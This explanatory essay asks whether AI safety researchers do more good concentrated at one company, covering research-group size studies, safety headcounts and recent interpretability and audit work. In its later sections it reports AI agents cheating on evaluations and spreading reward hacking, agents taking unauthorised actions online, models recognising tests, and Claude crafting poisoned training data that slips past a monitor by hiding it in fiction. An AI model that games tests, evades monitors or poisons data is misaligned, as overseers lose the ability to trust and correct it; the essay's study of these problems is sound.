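# The critical-mass argument for concentrating AI safety researchers in one company

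## What is the argument for putting safety researchers in one company?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the most capable level. All three employ safety researchers, whose main work is reducing serious harm from AI systems rather than making them more capable. Many researchers who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have gone to Anthropic, and some defend this with a critical-mass argument. They say that a safety group below a certain size achieves little, while each member of a group above that size achieves much more, so these researchers do more good together in one company than spread across several.

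Some safety researchers look for ways to supervise a model whose output people can no longer check themselves, a problem called scalable oversight. Others test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Interpretability researchers trace the calculations inside a model to find out how it reaches an answer, and AI control researchers design safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its operators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of outside experts grade nine AI companies, counts all of these as technical safety research in its company survey.

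All seven of Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to *Anthropic*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo (2026) from the news site The Information. They started the new company in 2021, saying they would put safety first. They were also among the people who had done most to make AI more capable. Several had worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data, and then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

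Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people worried about AI would develop it. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in models near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback guided by written principles. Researchers also need to watch how safety properties change as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence is likely to come only from work on them. The company concedes that research motivated by safety could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

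That argument supports doing safety research at a frontier company. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have frontier models, so the case for concentrating researchers in one company requires further premises.

### The premises

Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in the July 2025 episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that grouping safety researchers together could give "a critical mass who can make research progress on really difficult topics", while spreading them out would put "some people with their eye on the ball everywhere" that a frontier model might be trained. His guest, Holden Karnofsky, favoured grouping for most people but not all. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to one of its co-founders. Wiblin estimated the family's stake in the company at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions.

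Written out in full, the argument for clustering runs as follows:

1. Safety researchers produce more per person in a large group than in a small one.
2. A large safety group influences what its company trains and releases.
3. The example of that company changes what other companies do.
4. Other companies sideline the few safety researchers they have, who therefore achieve little.

Therefore most safety researchers should gather in one place.

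Nothing in the list is specific to Anthropic. Supporters choose the company because of where the researchers already work. If size is what matters, the largest existing group is the natural one to join, whether or not it was the best place to start.

### Threshold or increasing returns

In nuclear physics, "critical mass" is the smallest amount of a material such as uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Taken literally, the phrase implies a threshold. People who apply it to research groups often mean, more loosely, that each added person contributes more than the one before, which economists call increasing returns. The two ideas lead to different advice, as a made-up example shows.

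Suppose 100 researchers are choosing where to work. Assume first that there is a strict threshold, so a group of fewer than 30 produces nothing and a group of 30 or more produces one unit of useful work per member. Ten groups of ten produce nothing, and one group of 100 produces 100 units. But three groups of 33 produce 99 units, with one person left over. A strict threshold is therefore a reason to avoid groups smaller than 30, but it gives almost no reason to prefer one group of 100 to three groups of 33.

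If returns increase at every size, with output equal to the square of a group's headcount, one group of 100 produces 10,000 units and two groups of 50 produce 5,000 in total. Splitting a group in half halves total output, whatever the group's size. If returns diminish, with output equal to the square root of headcount, splitting raises total output. One group of 100 then produces 10 units, two groups of 50 produce about 14, and ten groups of ten produce about 32.

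Let V(n) be what a group of n people achieves. Putting everyone in one group gives the highest total if the gain from one more person, V(n+1) − V(n), keeps rising with n. So the case for one company over three or four depends on each new researcher still adding more than the last at the size Anthropic's safety staff has already reached, not only in smaller groups.

The claim that concentration raises research output doesn't require a sharp threshold in group size. The usual mechanism is agglomeration, the gain in output that comes from similar workers being close together. A researcher with a failing experiment can ask a nearby colleague who has seen the same failure, and a bigger group can employ specialists.

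Safety researchers' influence over training and release might grow smoothly as they sit in more meetings and build more of the tools that a release depends on. Or it might jump once managers can no longer ship a model over their objections, because too many people who are hard to replace would refuse to help. In the second case, the threshold depends on the group's size relative to the company's. Anthropic had about 3,000 employees in May 2026, by Palazzolo's figure, and a group large enough to influence decisions in a company of 300 may be too small to do so in one ten times the size.

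The effect on other companies depends less on the size of the safety group. Karnofsky describes three ways a frontier company can reduce risk beyond its own operations. It can produce exportable work, meaning cheap safety measures that competitors adopt. It can gather and publish evidence about what powerful models do. And it can start a race to the top, in which a company that wins staff or customers by being safer pushes its rivals to become safer too. Only the race to the top depends directly on where researchers choose to work. Each recruit adds about as much to it as the last, so it works without a threshold or increasing returns, as long as rivals notice that they are losing people they wanted to hire.

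The claim that small groups get sidelined does need a true threshold, or something close to one, because it implies that a handful of people at another company achieve next to nothing. But in the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin worries that some company might have nobody inside to argue for adopting cheap and effective safety techniques. If he is right, the first few people at a company are the most valuable, and returns diminish from the start.

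A real threshold can also be a reason to join a company other than Anthropic. In the example above, the most valuable recruit is the one who brings a group of 29 to 30. If another company's safety team is just short of the size at which managers start to listen, the next researcher should go there.

### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about this subject often switch between three claims, any of which can be true while another is false: that Anthropic does good, that its safety staff do good on average, and that one more person should join them.

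Whether Anthropic does good depends on everything the company does, including its part in the commercial race. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute panel gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade of the nine companies it assessed. That grade compares Anthropic with its rivals, but it can't show whether the world would be safer without the company, because even the most careful company can push the others to move faster.

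The safety staff could be doing good even if the company as a whole does harm. An engineer who makes it harder to extract bioweapons advice from a model has reduced a risk, whether or not the company should have built the model. The company could also do good mainly through people who are not safety researchers, such as those who secure its computers or negotiate with governments.

Whether one more researcher should join Anthropic depends on what would happen otherwise. If Anthropic would have filled the post with someone nearly as good, the new recruit adds only the difference between the two. Joining also means giving up whatever the recruit would have done at Google DeepMind, in a government institute or at a university.

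With increasing returns, each added researcher contributes more than the one before. The next one would therefore contribute more than the current average, so the existing staff's good record is a reason to join. This inference fails under diminishing returns, because forty excellent researchers may have done a great deal of good and left little for the forty-first to add. Someone who cites Anthropic's published research as a reason to join is therefore relying on an assumption about how returns change with group size, usually without stating it.

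### How concentrated the field is

Anthropic's reputation has clearly helped it recruit. Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher, moved there from OpenAI in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI had put "shiny products" first, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some of its top engineers. Joe Carlsmith's farewell post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, also describes leaving one of the field's main funders to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. It is hard to say how large this recruiting advantage is overall.

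Effective altruism, a movement devoted to finding the most effective ways of doing good, has supplied many of the AI safety field's researchers and much of its money. In an online forum debate about the movement, one commenter estimated that about 55% of its safety talent, weighted by ability, was at Anthropic. The commenter, who was arguing that the movement and the company are closely intertwined, had counted names in spreadsheets made over several years and asked other people about the number. Listing organisations with full-time safety employees gave a share substantially above 50%, which the commenter thought was an overcount. Another participant was sceptical, especially if the figure was meant to include non-technical people. The weights were based on the commenter's own judgement of people's ability, and the commenter did not give them in the exchange.

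A headcount of the whole field gives a very different figure. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It counts 40 of the technical workers at Anthropic, which is under 7%, and 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The two estimates do not strictly contradict each other, because they are shares of different groups. The headcount includes university groups in Beijing and Wisconsin, training programmes and security start-ups, and it counts every person once. The forum estimate covers one movement and gives some people much more weight than others.

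The figure of 40 is probably too low, though. The count was based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research, and its compiler described the final number for each organisation as an intuitive guess. One reader was surprised at how few people the count listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another put Google DeepMind's team above 40, where the count had 30. In a separate forum exchange, someone at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience of technical safety work, but expected to be wrong about two or so. Twenty-one of the 30 had gained that experience on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so a good part of Anthropic's critical mass came from other companies.

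Newer numbers cover only the companies. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, lists roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. That leaves around 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, so on this count OpenAI has the largest safety staff of the four.

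| Company | Technical safety staff, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Safety staff, 2026, Mentat on Olson | Number given to the Future of Life Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | no separate figure | none |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | no separate figure | none |
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 | none |
| Meta | 5 | outside the tally | none |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 | did not answer the survey |
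| Z.ai | not listed | outside the tally | 10+ |

Most of the thirteenfold gap between the two counts of OpenAI's safety staff must come from different meanings of "safety" rather than growth. The 2025 count includes only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and excludes anyone who splits their time. Olson's tally, as Mentat points out, doesn't define the term, so it could include people who moderate content or write policy.

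Even researchers disagree about what counts as safety research. Anthropic sorts its own research into capabilities, alignment capabilities (new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless) and alignment science (finding out whether those ways work). Alignment capabilities includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. The technique made chatbots better behaved and also made them worth paying for, and people in the field still argue about whether it was safety research. Anthropic holds that it was. Under that view, the number of safety researchers is higher because it includes many of the people at every company who turn raw models into products. Counting only alignment science gives numbers closer to those of 2025.

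The number of safety researchers at OpenAI matters to the critical-mass argument. If it had only 15, a newcomer might have little influence there, while 200 would be well past what most people would consider a critical mass.

Most of the companies have chosen not to disclose how many safety researchers they employ. The Future of Life Institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff work on its safety teams, with immediate product safety, such as blocking misuse, counted separately from longer-term research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", and all of those people work on product safety. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

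## Do researchers achieve more when many of them work together?

The first premise of the critical-mass argument is about research in general, so evidence from outside AI can test it. Economists and physicists have measured what happens to university scientists and inventors as they gain or lose colleagues. Colleagues could help in four main ways, some of which need a large group more than others.

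The most obvious benefit of working with many researchers is feedback, such as help with a failing experiment. But nobody can follow the work of 200 other people closely enough to give it, so the benefit probably levels off once a researcher has enough well-informed colleagues to ask.

Researchers can also share tools. Interpretability work needs software that records what happens inside a model, and one group can build it once for everybody. Computing power is harder to share, because staff at the same company compete for the same chips and a new colleague may leave fewer for the others.

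A larger group can include more specialists, such as someone who only writes tests of AI models' knowledge of biological weapons. Newcomers also learn things that nobody writes down, such as which results to distrust, by working next to experienced people. This kind of learning depends more on good supervisors than on the size of the group.

Researchers' computing power and access to unreleased models depend on which company employs them. They can exchange feedback and training with people at other companies if they are free to talk about their work, but at frontier AI companies they often aren't.

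### How research quality changes with group size

In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) tried to measure critical mass in British universities. They used the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the research universities submitted in each subject. A "group" here means all the researchers one university submitted in one subject, so it is closer to a department than to a laboratory team. The quality score came from the formula England's funding council used to allocate funding. Work with the top grade counted seven times as much as work two grades lower, and the weakest work counted for nothing.

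In their model, a group's total strength S is its quality per head multiplied by its headcount N. Each member contributes an amount a by working alone, and each pair of members adds an amount b by exchanging ideas. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so

S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2

Dividing by N gives the quality per head, a + b(N − 1)/2, which rises in a straight line as the group grows. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, ten people produce 14.5 units, or 1.45 each, and twenty people produce 39 units, or 1.95 each.

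Nobody can keep up a working relationship with an unlimited number of colleagues, however. Above a certain size, Kenna and Berche assume that the group breaks up into g subgroups with an average of m members. People then exchange ideas mainly within their own subgroup, and each pair of subgroups adds an amount c:

S = aN + bN(m − 1)/2 + cg(g − 1)/2

The middle term now grows only in proportion to N, because each newcomer joins a subgroup of fixed size. If the last term is small, quality per head stops rising. In the example above, 200 people split into subgroups of twenty, with no exchange between subgroups, still produce 1.95 units each.

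For each subject, Kenna and Berche fitted two straight lines to the scores and took the point where the lines meet as the upper critical size. They found the lower critical size by working out where one more researcher would raise total strength the most. A researcher who joins a very large group adds about as much as its average member, while one who joins a medium-sized group also makes the existing members more productive. Joining the medium-sized group therefore raises total strength more once that group has more than half the upper critical size, so the lower critical size is always half the upper one. Kenna and Berche describe groups below the lower size as vulnerable to extinction, but their formula doesn't include anything that would make a small group fail.

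| Subject | Lower critical size | Upper critical size |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Applied mathematics | 6 | 13 |
| Biology | 10 | 21 |
| Physics | 13 | 25 |
| Chemistry | 18 | 36 |
| Medical sciences | 20 | 41 |
| Computer science (three candidates) | 6, 16 or 25 | 11, 33 or 49 |

Three upper sizes fitted the computer science data almost equally well, perhaps because the subject combines several fields with different ways of working. The largest, 49 (plus or minus about 10), is also the largest found in any subject.

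These results count against a literal reading of "critical mass". A later review, *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015), called the change at the lower size "barely noticeable" and noted that the best groups are often not the biggest. In 2008, Lancaster ranked first for quality in physics with 26 physicists, while Cambridge had the largest group, with 141.

Berche and colleagues add that the best group for a new researcher to join may not be the best one for the field. The newcomer finds the most colleagues to work with in a large group, but people in a medium-sized group still have room for more working relationships, so the field gains more if the newcomer goes there. A safety researcher could be right to expect to do better work at Anthropic and still add more to the field by going somewhere else.

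All of this evidence is correlational, and quality could cause size because good departments attract staff. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but doubt that it is the main cause, because size would then keep rising with quality and the graphs would show no bend. But the bend could also appear if successful departments grew until student numbers, rather than research, limited their size. In computer science, their fitted lines explain less than half of the variation in quality between groups. Kenna and Berche also left out the engineering subjects, where they could see no clear pattern, and a lot of the safety research at a frontier company is engineering.

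### Inventors in the same city

The economist Enrico Moretti published the best-known study of inventors in 2021. Using US patents from 1971 to 2007, he compared each inventor's output in years when their cluster (all the inventors in one city and research field) was larger with their output in years when it was smaller. An inventor in a cluster twice as large filed about 5% more patents (an elasticity of 0.0676).

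That could happen without clusters helping anyone. Promising inventors may move to big cities just as their careers take off, or a local subsidy may attract inventors and pay for more patents at the same time. Moretti ran two further tests to rule out such explanations, but Wiebe (2026), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, found serious mistakes in both. The first test followed inventors who changed city but didn't use the resulting change in cluster size. The second relied on changes in the number of inventors in other cities, but the code calculated those changes without first sorting the data by city. After Wiebe fixed the mistakes, neither test showed a significant effect. The American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's paper, published Wiebe's comment in July 2026.

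Inventors in larger clusters file more patents, but the cluster may not be the reason. Wiebe doesn't rule out an effect, because errors in the data about who moved could hide one.

Wiebe's smaller corrections also show that patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations each, possibly because big firms file weak patents to use in lawsuits. But Wiebe's blog post *Moretti replication published in AER* reports that cluster size is much more strongly linked to patenting among large clusters than among small ones. If that link were causal, it would suggest that extra size helps most in clusters that are already large. Kenna and Berche found the opposite pattern in universities, where quality per head rose more slowly above the upper size and in many subjects stopped rising.

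A newer study with a different design does find that proximity helps. Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, studied moves within the United States by the most productive 5% of inventors between 1977 and 2009. Because top inventors may prefer places that are already doing well, the study used only the variation in moves predicted by differences in state income tax. One additional top inventor raised local inventors' patents by 6%. The gain was still 4% among local inventors who had a different employer from the newcomer and had never co-invented with them.

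So a good part of the benefit reached people in other organisations. But the 6% figure doesn't apply to one more recruit in San Francisco, because the average area received about 0.4 top inventors a year. One more is a big change for most places but a tiny one for the Bay Area. Murata and Nakajima also count patents without accounting for their quality, so Wiebe's finding about citations is a reason for caution here too.

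### Scientists who lose their colleagues

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. Some departments lost several of their best people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to how well the remaining staff were doing. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) uses these dismissals to test whether good colleagues in the same department make a scientist more productive. It covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938, and finds no sign that those who kept their posts published less after losing colleagues, even outstanding ones.

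In another version of the paper, Waldinger reports that professors' output did depend strongly on the quality of their co-author network, wherever its members worked. PhD students did much better when their own department had good professors, because they didn't yet have a professional network outside it.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the co-authors of 112 leading academic life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. The size of the decline depended more on how close their research topics were to the star's than on how close they had been to the star physically or socially. According to *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), a summary from MIT, the decline took several years to appear and did not affect collaborations already under way. That fits a loss of new ideas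 better than a loss of help with current projects.

Being in the same place seems to matter for inventors and hardly at all for professors, partly because the studies count different things. Waldinger follows established individuals, as do Azoulay and colleagues, while Murata and Nakajima add up the patents of a whole area. An area's total can rise because new people take up a subject, even if nobody already working on it becomes more productive.

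In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared the research fields of Jewish chemists who moved from Germany to the United States with those of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. The increase came from researchers new to those fields rather than from higher output by people already in them.

Colleagues in a university department also often work on unrelated problems. Moretti's clusters contain only people in the same research field, so their members are close in both location and subject, and evidence from the deaths of star scientists suggests that subject matters more. People who leave have also already passed on much of what they knew, so the effect of losing a colleague isn't simply the reverse of the effect of gaining one.

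Career stage may matter most for AI safety. The field's technical workforce roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so at least half of its members were fairly new. Many of these newcomers are probably more like Waldinger's students than the professors, and would gain from having experienced people nearby.

### How a leading group can keep others out

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared subfields where 452 eminent biomedical scientists had been active before dying prematurely with similar subfields that had not lost an eminent scientist. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less, but the number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average, according to the working-paper version of the study. These additional articles were unusually likely to be highly cited and to come from scientists who had not worked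 in the subfield before.

The newcomers stayed away from subfields where the star's former allies were unreceptive to outside ideas or controlled the resources. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their position a bit too long. Graff Zivin told Inverse, in *The Death of a Famous Scientist Breathes New Life Into Their Field*, that stars are still, by definition, very good for science.

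A company differs from a star scientist, and researchers don't need Anthropic's permission to publish on AI safety. But a company that employs a large share of a small field also employs many of the people who review the field's papers, advise its funders and train its newcomers. Researchers with a different approach may then struggle to find support, and they can't easily test their ideas on a frontier model. Measures of the company's output would not include this lost work, because people elsewhere would have done it.

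### One company, one city or one network

A safety staff of several hundred would be far above every upper size that Kenna and Berche estimated. Even the 40 people at Anthropic in the 2025 headcount exceed the upper size in most subjects. In Kenna and Berche's model, quality per head stays level or keeps rising slowly above that size, so a group that large has no reason to break up. But it would gain little from growing further, apart from the new members' own work. Several groups would produce about as much in total as one group with the same number of people, provided each was above the upper size.

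A safety staff is arguably several groups, since people who study the inside of a model may have little to discuss with people who test it for biological risks. The size of each speciality could therefore matter more than the total. Some specialities at Anthropic may still be small enough for each recruit to make their colleagues more productive. That is a good reason to join one of those teams, but a weaker reason to prefer one company, since several companies could each support teams of the right size.

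Many of the benefits of proximity don't require a shared employer. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so researchers split between the two would keep whatever they gain from living in the same city. They could also keep much of the benefit of a network if their employers let them publish and write papers together. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as the many safety researchers who moved to Anthropic from OpenAI and Google DeepMind must have done.

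The comparison with other fields is weakest on secrecy. German physicists published their results, and patents are public documents. A safety researcher at Anthropic may depend on an unreleased model, the records of its training and many chips, and can't discuss the details with a friend at OpenAI. For that kind of work, sharing an employer probably matters more than it did for the scientists and inventors in these studies. But the same secrecy prevents Anthropic's staff, however many work together, from examining other companies' unreleased models.

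## Has Anthropic's large safety staff produced better research and safer models?

Anthropic has published a great deal of safety research, but this supports the critical-mass argument only if the research depended on having so many people in one place. Some projects need a large team. Others could be done by a few people but require something only a frontier company has, such as an unreleased model or the filters it runs on its training data, and some require neither a large team nor that access.

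In its 2023 statement of views, Anthropic conceded that it might be possible to do useful safety experiments on smaller, less capable models. It didn't think this would be enough, partly because large models differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. The company's own research since then is a way to check this view.

### Looking inside models

Language models contain huge numbers of small units called neurons. For each piece of text, a neuron computes one number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the model's running calculation. Early interpretability researchers tried to understand models one neuron at a time, but many gave up because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to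 both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Much of the field turned instead to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites another model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this method to extract understandable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. All 26 authors were from Anthropic. Nobody outside the company could have read Claude's activations, and applying the method to a commercial model probably took a lot of engineering. Of all the research discussed here, this paper best fits the critical-mass argument.

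In 2026 several groups went back to studying neurons, and Anthropic wasn't the first. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can replace autoencoder features, because explaining a model's behavior takes about as few neurons as features. The paper has four authors, and its code comes from Transluce, a nonprofit lab. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in his October essay that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons.

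Cammarata and four of his colleagues worked on the technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They used a Qwen model whose internals anyone can download, and switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

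Anthropic's contribution, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), came two weeks later, on 23 November. It looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In an open Llama model, one neuron adds the name "John" when the text is about either of two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

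The practical results were more modest. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also used neurons to help show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.

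This work didn't need a large group or a secret model. It had two authors, one of them on a research fellowship at Anthropic, and they used models that anyone can download. They did benefit from their colleagues' work, because they interpreted the neurons' contributions with the Jacobian lens, a technique from other Anthropic researchers. The lens picks out words that a model is using internally but hasn't written. For example, a model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has may use "spider" internally but write only "eight". Anthropic has published the technique, though, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* lets anyone try it on an open Qwen model. An outsider could have used it too, though perhaps later and with less help.

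Outsiders also checked the results quickly. Eighteen days after the Goodfire paper, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported tests of the share of neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Goodfire's model had needed about 7.8%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each word or part of a word grew about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be harder to read than the Goodfire result implies. Only Anthropic's staff can check how easy Claude's neurons are to understand.

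### Testing models before release

Anthropic's interpretability team now spends much more of its time on work that needs Claude. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work. Over the past year it has moved towards research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text will miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has measured a similar change and reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

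One remedy is to monitor a model's activations directly. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind can do it with their own. If each company's models need this monitoring, each company needs people who can build it, which is a reason to spread interpretability researchers across companies.

Anthropic also audits each major model before release and publishes the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as "low". The company had previously rated the risk "very low", but incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain. The nonprofit METR separately examined how far the model could automate AI research, and its findings agreed with Anthropic's.

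The reasoning behind these ratings is long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages on misalignment and builds its case from eight main claims. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe form of misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four grounds for this:

- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour
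- the way it trained the models in question
- the results of the alignment audit

Anthropic thinks each of the four lines of evidence makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. If the four share a weakness, they support that conclusion less than they seem to. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

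A large staff probably helps most with audits on this scale. They bring together people who study biological weapons, computer security, interpretability and training, all of whom need access to the model before release. But OpenAI, which had about 200 safety staff in the March 2026 count, publishes similar documents. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities and includes a test for deception. The two companies' audits suggest that this work takes a large team, but not that the whole field needs only one.

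The audits don't catch everything, either. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August 2026 that a UK evaluation had found agents running on both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

### Research by AI agents

Two of Anthropic's recent studies used Claude to do much of the research, which could change how much a large human staff matters. The first, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), investigated whether an AI agent could find harmful training data that gets past developers' screening. Developers screen their data because other researchers had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general.

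The researchers asked Claude for training examples that would cause misalignment in a small research model but get past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic runs on its own data. They deliberately gave Claude an advantage by allowing it unlimited practice against the monitor. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The result shows a possible gap in one of several defences, but not that an outsider without access to the monitor could do the same.

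The study has four named researchers. One of them, Monte MacDiarmid, was also an author of the 2024 sparse autoencoder paper, so researchers do carry experience between projects inside the company. But this project needed the monitor rather than a large group. A small team elsewhere could repeat the experiment with its own filter, though it would learn less about Anthropic's defences.

The other study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), set Claude agents to work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a fix, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip, and then tried to improve the model's score on public safety tests. The best fixes also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

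Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to find fixes for the same problems. Their methods did worse than the agents' best ones, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. Eight hours isn't long for a research project, though, and comparing people with the best of the agents' attempts favours the agents. Existing tests can also score these problems. Chen and colleagues contrast them with harder tasks, such as scalable oversight, where there is no reliable test and flawed human judgement can let an agent's mistakes through.

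If agents can do this kind of research well, three people with enough computing power can now try more ideas than a much larger team could a few years ago. Adding a colleague would then help less on problems with a clear score, while judgement about the other problems would become scarcer. Anthropic's many chips may still give it an advantage, but it could keep that advantage with a smaller staff.

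### Research outside Anthropic

Some safety work is easier to do from outside AI companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) can give models from rival companies the same test, and readers have less reason to suspect it of favouring one of them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. A model that looks up the answer appears more capable than it is, so AISI's staff also check the transcripts by hand before publishing results.

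One person can do a lot of research with models that are already on sale. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, using six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and when an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

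Google DeepMind has helped outside researchers by releasing Gemma Scope 2, a set of sparse autoencoders and similar tools for its open Gemma 3 models. Neuronpedia hosts the tools, and a university group can use them without paying to train its own.

Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a competitive frontier company, but that outside groups have advantages of their own and can do just as much good. The research above fits that view fairly well. Author lists give a rough idea of how many people each project took:

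| Study | Named authors | Needed a large group? | Needed privileged access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues (Anthropic) | 26 | Probably | Yes, to Claude's activations |
| Balcells Obeso and colleagues (Anthropic) | 4 | No | Partly, to a realistic data monitor |
| Chen and colleagues (Anthropic fellowship) | 3 | No | Probably not |
| Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic) | 2 | No | No |
| Tigges and colleagues (Goodfire) | 5 | No | No |
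| Arora and colleagues (Transluce code) | 4 | No | No |
| Vaid | 1 | No | No |

Author lists leave out the engineers who built the tools and the colleagues who gave advice, so they understate what a large company provides. They also don't measure the quality of the research. A proper comparison would divide the value of each group's research by the number of people who produced it, and both numbers are hard to get. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and Anthropic hasn't disclosed its safety headcount. Counting papers would be a poor substitute, because a team that spends months auditing an unreleased model may publish one system card and no papers.

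### How the companies' models compare

Anthropic's models do well in independent tests, as they should if a large safety staff makes a company's models safer, but OpenAI's do better in the most recent comparison of how often AI agents cheat. The comparison covers 20 models and is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

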